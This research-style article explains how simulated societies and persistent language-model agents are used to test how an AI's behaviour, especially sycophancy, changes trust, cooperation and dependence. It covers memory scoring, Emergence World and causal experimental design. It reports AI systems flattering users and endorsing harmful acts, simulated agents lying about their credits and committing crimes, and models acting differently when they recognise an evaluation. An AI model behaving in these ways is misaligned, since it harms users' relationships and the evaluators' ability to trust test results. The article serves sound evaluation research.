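# Simulated societies and persistent agents as tests of how AI behaviour affects relationships

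## What are relationship effects, and why study them in simulation?

A relationship effect is a change that an AI system's behaviour causes in trust, cooperation, dependence or vulnerability between two people, a person and an AI system, or two AI agents. Researchers study these effects both with volunteers and in simulated societies, where language models play the people.

Suppose a woman has quarrelled with her sister over their mother's care and talks about it every evening with an AI assistant that always takes her side. It tells her that her anger makes sense, that she has done enough already, and that she need not be the one to call. Each reply looks kind, and a reviewer who read only one would find little to object to. Yet after a month the sisters may no longer be speaking, and part of the harm would fall on the sister who never used the assistant.

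A single harmful reply is easier to catch. In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told his companion chatbot that he planned to assassinate Queen Elizabeth, and the chatbot replied that the plan was "very wise". Anyone can flag that reply without reading the rest of the conversation. The sisters' case has no such reply, so a tester has to look at the whole month.

Experiments with real people support parts of this account. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people to recall a real conflict and discuss it with an AI over eight rounds of chat. Half talked to a sycophantic AI, one that flatters and agrees excessively, and half to an AI that disapproved of their conduct. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise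 or otherwise make amends. The study measured intentions after one chat, and the other AI's disapproval may explain some of the difference.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran a longer trial that compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one. The 1,364 US adults either had no AI or discussed personal dilemmas with an assigned AI in twelve sessions over three weeks. The sycophantic group ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but spent no less time with other people. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation did not make participants blame the other person more. The measured effect at three weeks is small, and neither team observed a broken relationship, so the silence between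 the sisters remains a hypothesis.

### Trust, cooperation and vulnerability

Trust here means one party's readiness to rely on another that could let it down. Researchers can measure it through questionnaires or behaviour. Cheng and colleagues used a questionnaire that separates performance trust (belief that the other party is capable) from moral trust (belief in its integrity), and found both 6 to 9 per cent higher after sycophantic replies. Behavioural measures include costly verification, for example how often a party pays to check a partner's work. Paying less often than a stranger would counts as trust.

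Cooperation means acting for a shared benefit when each party could gain by holding back. For example, two sisters both do better if they take turns looking after their mother, but each is tempted to leave it to the other.

Vulnerability is a party's exposure to harm from someone else's conduct. A person may already be vulnerable because of depression, loneliness or youth. Testers represent this kind of vulnerability with a vulnerability persona, a profile that gives a simulated person a specified weakness. Vulnerability can also grow during the relationship through dependence, which is reliance on the AI for things the person used to get elsewhere or could not easily replace. Ibrahim and colleagues found that after three weeks, people using the sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family.

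These quantities can move in opposite directions. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, trust in the AI rose while willingness to repair the human relationship fell. A report that "trust increased" is therefore of little use unless it specifies who trusts whom.

### The parts of a testbed

The target AI is the system under test, here the assistant. Researchers surround it with simulated people, which are language-model agents that stand in for humans (many papers call them "simulated users"). One agent would play the woman and another her sister, each from a written profile.

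The environment determines what the agents can do and what happens to them. It delivers messages, moves the clock forward, enforces limits on money or movement, and introduces events, such as a fall that puts the mother in hospital. Memory lets the agents carry the quarrel from one day to the next. A persistent agent is one whose memory or internal state lasts from one interaction to the next, and designs for that memory vary considerably. A judge, which may be a language model or a person, then scores the transcript for how often the assistant sided with the woman and whether she called her sister.

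A run is one complete execution of the simulation. It counts as one observation, even if it contains thousands of messages, because what happens on day 20 depends on what happened on day 3.

The user, the AI or both can remember earlier conversations. In the three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues reset the chat history after every session, so any effects that built up did so only in the participants. Commercial assistants, however, increasingly remember their users. In a testbed, researchers can run the target AI with and without memory and compare the results.

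### From rule-based agents to language models

Simulated societies are much older than language models. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which dates from around 1970, agents from two groups occupy squares on a grid. An agent moves to an empty square if the share of its neighbours from its own group is below a threshold. Even a mild preference for one's own group can leave the grid sharply divided. Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell later built Sugarscape, a richer artificial society based on the same principle. These agent-based models show how simple individual rules can produce a pattern in a group. However, they do not include conversation, so they cannot be used to study how bad advice affects a relationship.

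Language models removed that limit. In 2023 Joon Sung Park and colleagues built Smallville, a virtual town of 25 agents that each began as a one-paragraph description. The software recorded each agent's experiences in English, retrieved the relevant ones when the agent had to act, and had the model use them to reflect and plan. The researchers' only prompt was a suggestion to hold a Valentine's Day party. Over the next two days the agents passed on invitations, asked one another out and agreed on when to arrive.

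Smallville prompted an early proposal for testing companion AIs, chatbots that people use as friends, partners or confidants. The worry was that short test dialogues miss what happens when such a system becomes part of someone's life. Flattery may do little damage in a single query, but months of agreeable diet advice could be dangerous for a person with an eating disorder. The proposal was to make the companion AI the confidant of one language-model agent in a simulated town. That agent would have a home, money and neighbours, and live through several simulated weeks.

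Testers would choose the agent's problems to fit the question they were studying. An agent with radical political views would show whether the companion AI encourages or moderates those views, and an agent with mental health difficulties would show how well it supports someone in distress. Other agents might face a contract dispute or plan a fraud. Language models would count the companion AI's undesirable replies, and the testers would track changes in the agent's attitudes and behaviour against benchmarks set with help from experts in medicine, law and psychotherapy. Language-model agents may be very poor models of human users, a caveat in the proposal that still holds. The method is therefore better suited to studying the companion AI than to predicting its effect on individual people.

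Simulations have since grown longer. Smallville lasted 48 hours, Emergence World two weeks and AI Village 435 days so far, according to Shaastra, a magazine of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. For Emergence World, the startup Emergence AI ran five 15-day simulated societies, each under a different model. Angelo (2026) reports in Fortune that the society under Grok had 180 crimes and died out within four days, while Claude's was the safest. Each model was run only once, so a second run might produce a different ranking.

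Other researchers have built environments specifically for measurement. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) tests whether agents find and use chances to cooperate in unfamiliar situations. The agents' interests partly align and partly conflict, and they interact entirely in natural language.

### Reasons to simulate, and the main doubt

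Researchers cannot deliberately expose children or ill people to harm to measure its effects. Cheng and colleagues, for example, designed their human experiments to keep risk low and used ordinary interpersonal conflicts. But when they gave 11 leading models statements about harmful acts, including forgery, deception and self-harm, the models endorsed the act 47 per cent of the time on average. Researchers should not use volunteers to study what a month of such endorsement does to someone who is already unwell, but they can put a simulated person with a vulnerability persona through it without hurting anyone.

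Another reason is that relationships with digital companions can last months or years. Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* that the accumulated experience helps make these relationships immersive. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) describe a mismatch between how developers train these systems, by rewarding human approval in brief, isolated exchanges, and how people use them, over long periods. Features that appeal at first may lose their appeal or do harm later, but a short test would give them a high score.

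Long trials with people are slow, and the technology changes in the meantime. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments between January and April 2026 on a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. They leave open whether the effects they found would grow or level off over months or years. A simulation can cover months of simulated time in hours, and researchers can rerun it when a new model comes out.

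An equally important reason to use simulation is that researchers can replay events. They can save the state of the simulated world on the evening of a quarrel, then restart it with a different target AI and keep everything else the same. This lets them compare how a flattering assistant and a frank one affect the same quarrel, which they couldn't do with real people.

The main reason for doubt is that the simulated woman is a language model with a profile, not a real person with a sister to lose. A developer probably trained the underlying model to be agreeable, which may make her forgive or give in more readily than a person would. The difference between how simulated and real people behave in the same task is called the sim-to-real gap, and researchers have to measure it for each task. Gabriel and colleagues ask developers for both tests in safety sandboxes and longitudinal studies, such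 as randomised controlled trials.

### Three kinds of claim

A testbed may support a claim about how the target AI behaves, about how other artificial agents react to it, or about how it would affect real people. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a result that strongly supports one may only weakly support another.

Suppose the target AI takes the woman's side on 28 of 30 simulated evenings. This is a finding about the target AI, and it requires only that the simulated woman's messages resemble what a real user might write and that the judge scores the replies correctly. The finding can still be misleading if the target AI recognises the test and behaves differently as a result.

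Suppose the simulated woman stops calling her simulated sister in 40 of 50 runs with the flattering assistant, and in 10 of 50 with a neutral one. This result shows how these language-model agents react, but it is only a hypothesis about human families. Where companies deploy agents that trade or negotiate with one another, however, researchers want to understand the artificial agents themselves.

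This is the setting that concerns the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation among AI systems. Sandboxes and testbeds are the first of four priority areas in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026). The argument, in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds*, is that a shortage of realistic and reproducible environments holds back safety research on agents that work for different owners. The foundation wants populations of frontier-model agents that interact over long periods with realistic tools, memory, budgets and channels of communication. It sets five requirements:

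- scale, in the number of agents and the variety of their tools and knowledge;
- fidelity to the behaviour of frontier agents;
- external validity, meaning a principled account of when to trust the results outside the simulation and when not to;
- safety, so that researchers can study dangerous collective behaviour without letting it loose;
- reproducibility, so that they can compare methods.

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* (November 2025), associate director Cecilia Elena Tilli argues against relying on simulated scenarios. She says that toy experiments such as the Prisoner's Dilemma give no robust evidence about advanced agents. Results from simple games generalise badly, and in complex games it is hard to tell cooperativeness from general reasoning skill. Current agents respond strongly to a scenario's wording and have probably met the classic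 games in training. They are also weak at pursuing goals, so apparent cooperation may just be incompetence. Models may also act differently when they recognise an evaluation.

Tilli would measure separate properties of an agent across many tasks, such as trustworthiness (whether it keeps commitments even when this puts it at a disadvantage) and exploitability (how easily other agents can take advantage of it). Researchers would then use simulation to check whether agents with known properties produce the predicted outcomes. This position is compatible with the funding call up to a point, since the call is also not limited to stylised games. But greater realism does not remove Tilli's objection about complexity, because the more a simulated society resembles the world, the harder it is to say why its members cooperated.

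Claims about real people need data from real people. One check would be to put simulated people through the twelve sessions that Ibrahim and colleagues used and see whether their social satisfaction drops by about 0.2 points while their time spent with others stays the same, as happened with the human participants. A testbed in which friendships collapsed within three weeks would fail. Passing would give some reason to trust the testbed's results for US adults over three weeks, but much less for children, ill people and longer periods, the cases that make simulation attractive.

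## How are simulated agents made to persist?

A language model retains nothing from one call to the next. For a simulated woman to remember in March that her sister let her down in February, the software around the model has to save the event, find it at the right moment and add it to the model's prompt. Each of these steps can fail, and a failure can look like a change in how the woman feels about her sister.

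### The memory stream

*Generative Agents* (2023) describes in detail Smallville, a simulated town of 25 agents that much later work builds on. Each agent has a memory stream, a list of what it has perceived and done. Each entry is an English sentence with timestamps for when it was created and last used. The first entries come from the agent's one-paragraph biography, which the software splits at the semicolons. Later entries record observations, such as a neighbour's remark about the election or an empty refrigerator.

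The stream soon outgrew the context window, the amount of text that a model can read at once. Irrelevant memories can also distract a model even when they fit. So whenever an agent has to act, the software scores its memories and passes only the highest-scoring ones to the model:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency is 0.995 raised to the number of game hours since the agent last retrieved the memory, so it halves about every six game days. The language model rates each memory's importance from 1 to 10 once, when the memory is new. Cleaning a room gets a 2, and asking a crush out on a date gets an 8. For relevance, the software converts the memory and the current situation into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and calculates how similar they are. It then rescales all three scores so that the lowest value among the memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes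 1, and adds them with equal weight.

Suppose the sister asks to borrow £300, and the woman has four memories. The inputs below are invented, but the arithmetic follows Smallville's formula.

| Memory | Hours since last retrieved | Importance | Similarity | Recency + importance + relevance, rescaled | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She borrowed £200 and never paid it back | 720 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.00 + 1.00 + 1.00 | 2.00 |
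| She sat up with Mum so that I could sleep | 144 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.48 + 0.71 + 0.50 | 1.69 |
| We talked about a television series | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 + 0.14 + 0.50 | 1.64 |
| I made breakfast | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.98 + 0.00 + 0.00 | 0.98 |

The unpaid loan ranks first even though it is a month old. If the prompt has room for two memories, it will include the old debt and the sister's kindness when the model generates the woman's decision. But if the model had originally rated the unpaid loan 4 instead of 8, its score would fall to 1.60, behind both the night with their mother (1.98) and the television series (1.70). The prompt would then omit the loan, and the woman might lend the money as if nothing had happened.

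Retrieving a memory also resets its recency to the maximum, which makes it more likely to be retrieved again. A target AI that mentioned the unpaid loan every evening could keep it near the top of the agent's list of memories, whatever advice the AI gave.

### Reflection, planning and the ablation study

Smallville's agents also reflect on their memories, because a list of events does not amount to an opinion of someone. When the importance ratings of recent events total more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the software shows the model the latest 100 memories and asks for the three most salient questions it could answer from them. It then retrieves memories for each question and asks the model for insights, with the evidence for each. When the researchers asked an agent named Klaus which acquaintance he would spend an hour with, he chose the dormitory neighbour he passed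 most often if he had only raw observations, but chose Maria, who shares his interest in research, if he also had reflections.

The agent stores an insight such as "my sister is careless with other people's money" in the stream as a new memory. This memory competes for retrieval with memories of the events behind it, and later reflections can build on it. A judgement can therefore keep influencing an agent after those events no longer appear in the prompt.

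Planning keeps an agent's behaviour consistent over a day. The model sketches the day in five to eight blocks, then breaks these into hours and then into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. Without a plan, an agent named Klaus would eat lunch at 12:00, 12:30 and 1:00.

When one agent notices another, the software uses a question about their relationship to retrieve memories, and the model summarises them. That summary helps the model decide whether to start a conversation and what to say first. The model therefore writes a new account of the relationship at each meeting, and Smallville has no fixed record of it.

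To find out what each part contributed, the researchers ran an ablation study, in which they removed parts and compared the results. They interviewed agents at the end of two game days, using the full architecture and three versions without access to some or all of the memories. Crowdworkers who had watched a replay of each agent's life wrote a fifth set of answers. One hundred people then ranked the five sets by believability. The ratings, on a scale devised for multiplayer games, were:

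- full architecture: 29.89
- no reflection: 26.88
- no reflection or planning: 25.64
- crowdworkers: 22.95
- no observations, reflection or planning: 21.21

All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the agents with no memory.

The study tested how agents talked about their past. All versions of the agents answered questions about the same two days, which the full architecture had produced. The researchers expect that this understates the differences between versions. The study also measured how believable the answers were, and a believable answer can be wrong. One agent said that her neighbour, who shared a name with the economist Adam Smith, had written *The Wealth of Nations*.

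Smallville's measure of relationships counted two agents as connected if each knew of the other. The share of possible pairs that were connected rose from 0.167 to 0.74 in two days, and only 6 of 453 answers about acquaintances were hallucinated. This shows that agents remembered meeting, but the measure doesn't distinguish friends from enemies.

### Relationships as text and as numbers

Memories stored as text can record mixed feelings. A simulated woman's memories can describe her sister as generous with her time and hopeless with money, and the woman can reread both facts before she decides what to do. Her trust in her sister is harder to measure, because researchers have to interview her, ask a judge to score her words or watch what she does. Her interview answers will depend partly on which memories the software retrieves.

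The way the software presents those memories can also change an agent's answers, even if nothing new has happened to the agent. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Multi-agent Social Simulation Framework*, added a step in which the model lists what it needs to know and then extracts only that from the retrieved text. They tested it on questions about characters from film and television scripts. GPT-4 ranked the system's answers to the memory questions first 43.9 per cent of the time with the extra step and 25.6 per cent without it.

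The alternative is to store the relationship as an explicit variable. A trust matrix is a table with a row and a column for every agent, in which each entry gives one agent's trust in another, for example from 0 to 1. The two directions can differ, so the woman may trust her sister less than her sister trusts her. A simple rule updates an entry after each dealing:

new trust = old trust + 0.2 × (outcome − old trust)

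Here the outcome is 1 for a kept promise and 0 for a broken one. If trust starts at 0.50, a broken promise lowers it to 0.40, and a kept promise then raises it to 0.52.

Researchers can plot this number every day, compare it across runs and set its starting value exactly. But the rule determines how trust recovers. If trust starts at 0.50, a betrayal followed by a kept promise leaves it above 0.50, whereas if it starts at 0.80, the same two events leave it at about 0.71. A designer could give betrayals more weight or cap how far trust moves in one exchange, but if trust then recovered slowly in the simulation, that would only reflect the designer's assumption. The number also has no effect unless the system uses it to shape the agent's behaviour, and putting "trust: 0.40" in a model's prompt may change its output very little.

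Berga (2026), in *Building Socio-Affective Artificial Intelligence for Interactive Multi-Agent Simulations*, makes that link with a formula. In AGIMUD, software for text-based worlds that people and agents share, a language model proposes actions and the software picks the one with the highest total utility:

U = M + Π − Δ − ½Φ

M measures how well the action fits the agent's personal values, and Π measures how well it fits social norms. Δ is a deduction for suspected deception. Φ is based on the Shapley value, a game theory measure of what each member contributes to a group.

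To calculate Δ, the software adds up the differences between the agent's beliefs and those it attributes to the other party. It applies the deduction only after a warning sign, such as a contradictory message. Suppose the woman puts the chance of repayment at 0.3 and thinks that her sister puts it at 0.9. The deduction is 0.6 if the sister has contradicted herself and zero if she has not, so a consistent liar incurs no deduction. AGIMUD's catalogue also classifies actions in advance, with sharing resources as cooperative and hoarding them as selfish. This makes cooperation easy to count, but a gift meant to put someone in debt would also count.

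Concordia, the framework behind the mixed-motive tests described earlier, can keep facts separate from agents' memories. Its agents work alongside a second generative model, the game master. *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (2024) explains that agents tell the game master what they want to do, and it generates a statement of what happens. The game master also moves the clock forward and updates grounded variables, the quantities that the simulation tracks. If the sisters' bank balances were grounded variables, researchers could see that the £200 was never repaid, even if both agents had forgotten the loan.

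Each Concordia agent stores what it observes in its own associative memory. The designer chooses the components that draw on this memory, so an agent could hold a relationship as text, as a number or as both. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (2023), which introduced Concordia, treats the agents as neither reinforcement learners nor rational utility maximisers, whereas AGIMUD's agents always take the action with the highest score.

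### Fifteen days in Emergence World

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) combines text and variables to make agents persist. Each of the five 15-day worlds described earlier had ten agents. Four worlds each used a single model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini. The fifth mixed all four. All five worlds had the same roles, rules and map, and every agent began with three credits, no memories of events and neutral relationships. Agents spent credits to recharge their energy and died if it reached zero.

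Each agent has three memory systems. Episodic memory is an automatic, timestamped record of events, actions and dialogue, which the agent has to search. A diary holds summaries that the agent writes for itself. In the relationship record, the agent labels every other agent with one of 20 options, such as collaborator, rival or best friend, and researchers can count these labels. At the start of each turn, the agent's prompt lists these relationships as text, with the trust level, tone, number of interactions and a short reason.

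The survival and deception figures below come from Akkil and colleagues. The crime counts cover punches, thefts and arson, and come from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's own account.

| World | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | 5 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 12 |
| Grok | 0 (ended after about four days) | 183 | 4 |
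| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within seven days) | 2 | 0 |

A low crime count can mean different things. The GPT-5-mini agents broke few rules, but they also failed to do what they needed to survive. The Claude agents kept order and passed new laws, but told the most confirmed lies. Typically, an agent told its neighbours that it had no credits and was about to shut down, while the ledger showed that it still had some. The researchers counted each message separately, so one plea to five neighbours counted as five deceptions. All the messages the judge flagged in the Claude world came from about six episodes. The count excludes 11 of the flagged messages, which were part of deception experiments the agents had openly declared.

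"Rival" is one of the relationship labels, so a high number of declared relationships doesn't mean that agents got on well. Gemini's world had the most declared relationships, 43 of a possible 90, and also the most crimes.

### Chance, prompts and provocation

Akkil and colleagues ran each world configuration several times, though they do not say how many, and they publish figures from one representative run per world. They report that the numbers varied but the overall character of each world stayed the same. In a Euronews report on these simulations, *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds*, Desmarais describes five worlds and mentions no repeats, which gives the impression that each world ran once.

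The repeated runs make it less likely that Grok's collapse was a fluke. But without knowing the number of runs or how much their results varied, readers can't tell whether 683 crimes is typical of a Gemini world. Each run counts as one observation, even though it has ten agents. The researchers make no statistical claims about how the models rank. The published totals for the mixed world also differ, as the paper's breakdown gives 237 violations while Emergence AI reports 352 crimes.

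The prompts also make the models harder to compare. Agents had instructions to keep up their "influence", with punching and intimidation listed among the ways to do it, but the same prompts described physical violence as criminal. The conflict mediator's role description contained instructions to manufacture conflict, including through physical confrontations. The models may have differed mainly in how they resolved these contradictions.

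The mixed world is the most relevant to relationship effects because it shows how agents respond to neighbours that behave differently from them. Violations made up 4.6 per cent of Grok agents' actions in their own world and 0.4 per cent in the mixed one. For Claude agents, the share rose from zero to 0.04 per cent. Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift, meaning that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of those around it. Some of the fall for Grok may come from the change of roles, because Grok played all ten roles in its own world but only three in the mixed one, and conflict mediator was not one of them.

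The Claude figure comes from three acts by one agent, Kade, against a Gemini agent named Flora. Flora burned Kade's home and the shared library twice each. On day 10, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice. Kade committed no violations in 1,826 actions in the Claude world and three in 4,122 in the mixed world. If Kade's chance of a violation per action were the same in both worlds, it would still complete 1,826 actions without one about a quarter of the time. The clean record of all ten agents in the Claude world is stronger evidence of a difference, but no one was burning down those agents' homes. Retaliation by an agent that remembers being harmed explains the episode at least as well as a drift in norms does.

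According to Emergence AI, crime in the mixed world levelled off when seven of the ten agents died. A simple explanation is that fewer agents were left to commit crimes. The paper suggests that violence may have reached saturation or that the population developed some internal restraint. Researchers would need the crime rate per surviving agent before they could claim that the survivors had learned to get along.

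Agents in Emergence World publish blog posts, put notices on a billboard and amend a constitution. These records persist outside any agent's memory, so an accusation can remain after the agent that made it is gone. Errors persist too. In the mixed world, the town hall marked a proposal to create an agent called Lux as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The survivors still adopted a welcome protocol, and two of them published a welcome letter. A researcher who measured relationships only from the town's documents would therefore find considerable warmth towards an agent that never existed.

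### Forty episodes with the same partner

In a simulated town, it is hard to tell a memory failure from the effects of everything else going on. *LIFELONG-SOTOPIA* (Goel and Zhu, 2025) uses a simpler setting, in which two characters meet for 40 episodes in a row. In each episode they share a situation but have private goals, such as persuading the other character to donate to a charity. GPT-4 scores each episode from 0 to 10 for believability (how natural and in character the behaviour is) and for how far the character achieves its goal.

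When the agents received full transcripts of all their earlier episodes, both scores fell over time for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1. GPT-4o's fell the most. Agents brought up earlier conversations at the wrong moment, took on the other character's personality or pursued a goal from a previous episode. People who played the same scenarios with a language-model partner kept high scores throughout.

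The size of the fall in believability depends partly on the scoring. GPT-4 at first missed obvious failures in later episodes, so Goel and Zhu gave it a checklist of eight faults and deducted five points for each one, which means two faults reduce a perfect score to zero. GPT-4 was also less reliable on some items than on others. A human checker disagreed with 17 of 50 judgments that a character had avoided repeating its exact goal.

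Goal scores are also ambiguous because some scenarios recur with a different charity, and a character who has already given may be less willing to give again. A later refusal could therefore reflect the history between the two characters. The human players' steady scores suggest that this does not explain the whole decline.

The agents did much better in another version, which gave them a 200- to 300-word summary of each earlier episode. The summaries covered what happened, which negotiating techniques worked and what the agents had learned about the other character. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 scored close to the maximum throughout, although Llama 3.1's scores still declined somewhat.

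Most of the scenarios, however, did not require any knowledge of the past. Goel and Zhu therefore wrote five that did, including some that followed up earlier events. Believability held steady, but goal scores dropped sharply for every model tested, while people did as well as before. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Even so, an agent can stay in character for 40 episodes without using the relationship's history, so a testbed needs some scenes that only an agent with the right memories can handle.

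### Memory faults that resemble relationship effects

A simulated agent that forgets a wrong can seem to have forgiven it. If a simulated woman's prompt omits a loan that was never repaid, she lends to the borrower again, and a judge who reads only her words may conclude that her trust has recovered. Partial recall produces stranger results. One Smallville agent, Tom, remembered that he had to discuss the election with Isabella at her Valentine's Day party, but he was not sure the party was happening.

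The record of what the software retrieved can distinguish some of these cases. The woman's decision to lend the money could reflect forgiveness only if the old debt was in the prompt. Otherwise, the run provides no evidence about forgiveness.

A summary can omit the detail that an experiment is meant to study. Suppose the woman's record of an evening says only that she was upset with her sister and decided not to call. If the assistant had talked her out of calling, the record leaves that out, and she will later treat the decision as her own. A summary that lists successful negotiating techniques, as in Lifelong-Sotopia, could also make agents more calculating in later meetings than a summary of how each person felt would. Researchers can check for losses by asking the woman factual questions at intervals and comparing her answers with the complete log.

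Agents also invent details. Isabella knew that a neighbour was running for mayor, but she claimed he would make an announcement the next day, which they had never discussed. If an agent invented a promise between the sisters, the failure to keep it could later cause what looks like a genuine grievance. *Generative Agents* warns that someone could deliberately use a carefully worded conversation to convince an agent that something happened when it did not. A target AI could do the same by accident, for example by confidently misremembering what the sister had said.

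Persona drift is an agent's gradual departure from the character in its profile. Isabella, a simulated café owner, received many suggestions for her party that did not match her interests, including a Shakespeare reading, and she rarely said no. She later said she was very interested in English literature. The researchers suspect the cause is instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests and also tends to make it polite and cooperative.

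In a test of an AI assistant, the same tendency could make the woman adopt the assistant's opinions, which would look like growing influence or dependence. If she spent more time with her sister, it could make her give way to her sister instead, which would look like reconciliation. Some change is realistic, because real people also pick up interests from friends. To see how much comes from the simulated woman herself, researchers can simulate the same weeks with an assistant that talks only about the weather and measure how much her views still change.

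## How can the effect of one AI's behaviour be isolated?

If a simulated woman stops calling her sister after a month of talking to a flattering assistant, she might have stopped anyway. To find out whether the assistant made a difference, researchers run the same month many times with the flattering assistant and many times with a different one, and compare the results. They keep the profiles, the family's circumstances, the memory system and the model behind each sister the same.

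Such a clean comparison is rare in real life, because people who are already quarrelling may be more likely to seek out a flattering assistant. Its users could then have worse relationships even if it did no harm. *From Plausible to Causal* (Goyal, Chandrasekharan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem on social media, where communities may adopt stricter rules because they already have more abuse. In a simulation, the researcher decides which assistant the woman gets, so her situation cannot influence the choice. Both versions of the simulation can also start from the same saved evening.

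The effect is the difference between two averages:

Δ = (A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₙ)/n − (B₁ + B₂ + … + Bₙ)/n

Each A is the outcome of one run with the flattering assistant, and each B is the outcome of one run with the comparison assistant. The n runs with each assistant form an arm. Δ (delta) is the average treatment effect, which *From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator* (2026) recommends for comparing parallel simulations.

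Ideally, the two assistants differ in only one respect. Researchers who swap one company's model for another's learn which product left the sisters further apart, but they can't attribute the difference to flattery, because the replies may also differ in length, warmth and quality of advice. It is better to give one model two sets of instructions, then have a judge check that one version flattered the woman and that the replies were otherwise alike.

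Even then, the model that plays the woman may infer too much from the change. It could respond to a blunt reply as if she had done something worse. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023) suggests telling the model which treatment the researchers are randomising and what the alternatives are. That may work for a single prediction, but if the simulated woman knew about the experiment, the simulation would no longer show an ordinary quarrel.

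### Outcomes and comparisons

Suppose the researchers measure three outcomes on day 30. All the numbers here are invented.

| Outcome | Flattering assistant | Neutral assistant | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to apologise, from 0 to 1, in a private interview | 0.45 | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Calls to her sister in the final week | 1.2 | 2.0 | −0.8 |
| Share of £100 she gives her sister for their mother's shopping | £52 | £60 | −£8 |

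The interview measures what the woman says she would do, while the other two outcomes measure what she does. Calls are easy to count, but some may be arguments. The researchers should choose one main outcome before the first run, because if they test three unrelated outcomes, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the risk of at least one false alarm is about 14 per cent. They should also interview a copy of the saved state, because a question about apologising might prompt her to apologise.

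The meaning of an effect depends on the comparison. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) counts an AI companion as harmful if people are worse off than they would be without it, or than they would be with a more responsibly designed one. A flattering assistant might leave a lonely woman better off than no assistant would, but worse off than a frank assistant would. When an experiment compares flattery with disapproval, adding a neutral arm can show how much each contributes to the difference. If willingness to apologise were 0.45 with flattery, 0.55 with neutral replies and 0.65 with disapproval, half of the gap between flattery and disapproval would come from the disapproval. Some experiments on people given flattering advice have no neutral arm, so they cannot separate the two effects.

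We can't tell from an average effect whether a particular break between sisters would have happened anyway. For yes-or-no outcomes, Goyal and colleagues borrow a method from research on extreme weather. In their invented example, online discussions turn into severe harassment 30 per cent of the time without a bot that answers the first uncivil message, and 8 per cent of the time with it. The probability that the bot's absence was necessary for the harassment is 1 − 0.08/0.30 = 0.73, so the bot would have prevented about three-quarters of the cases of severe harassment that occurred without it. The probability that its absence was sufficient is 1 − 0.70/0.92 = 0.24, so only about a quarter of the discussions that avoided severe harassment with the bot would have turned into it without the bot.

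If the sisters stopped speaking at the same rates, 30 per cent with flattery and 8 per cent without, flattery would explain most of the breaks that happened under it, but 70 per cent of the flattered pairs would still be speaking. The formulas assume that flattery never prevents a break. If it does, for example by giving some women the confidence to call their sisters, the formulas give only minimum values. Goyal and colleagues say that all such results depend on the simulator.

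### The number of runs

A single run per arm cannot separate the assistant's effect from luck. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) ran a simulated technology forum 30 times with identical settings and different random seeds, to measure how much the results varied by chance. The number of runs an experiment needs depends on that variation and on the smallest effect worth detecting:

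n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

Here n is the number of runs per arm, s is the standard deviation of the outcome between runs, and d is the size of the effect to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent risk of finding an effect when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of size d, which is called the experiment's power.

Suppose s is 0.2 and d is 0.1 for willingness to apologise. Both numbers are invented, and a real team would estimate s from trial runs. Then n = 2 × 7.84 × 0.04 / 0.01 = 62.7, so the researchers need 63 runs per arm, or 126 simulated months across both arms. An effect half as large would need about four times as many runs, or 251 per arm.

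### Why the run is the unit

People in the same simulated town affect one another, so interviewing all ten of them in each of 63 runs does not provide 630 independent observations. The clearest case is contact between the sisters. Every call that one makes is a call that the other receives, so counting it once for each sister would double the sample without adding any information.

Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, tested how much interaction matters. They made groups of eight copies of one model, gave each copy one of two private briefs about dividing a budget, and let the copies talk in pairs for 30 rounds. Before and after, each copy answered a ten-item personality questionnaire unrelated to the budget. Copies that had talked shifted their answers more than copies that had the same briefs but did not talk. The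 difference was about 0.9 points in total across the five traits, or about 0.18 points per trait.

This result alone does not show that the copies influenced one another, because each could have drifted on its own. In another condition, the copies wrote privately for as long as the others talked. In the first of two budget scenarios, the average shift was 1.68 points with conversation, 1.45 with private writing and 0.76 with neither. Most of the extra drift therefore came from producing a long text history, and the gap between conversation and private writing could be due to chance (p = 0.14).

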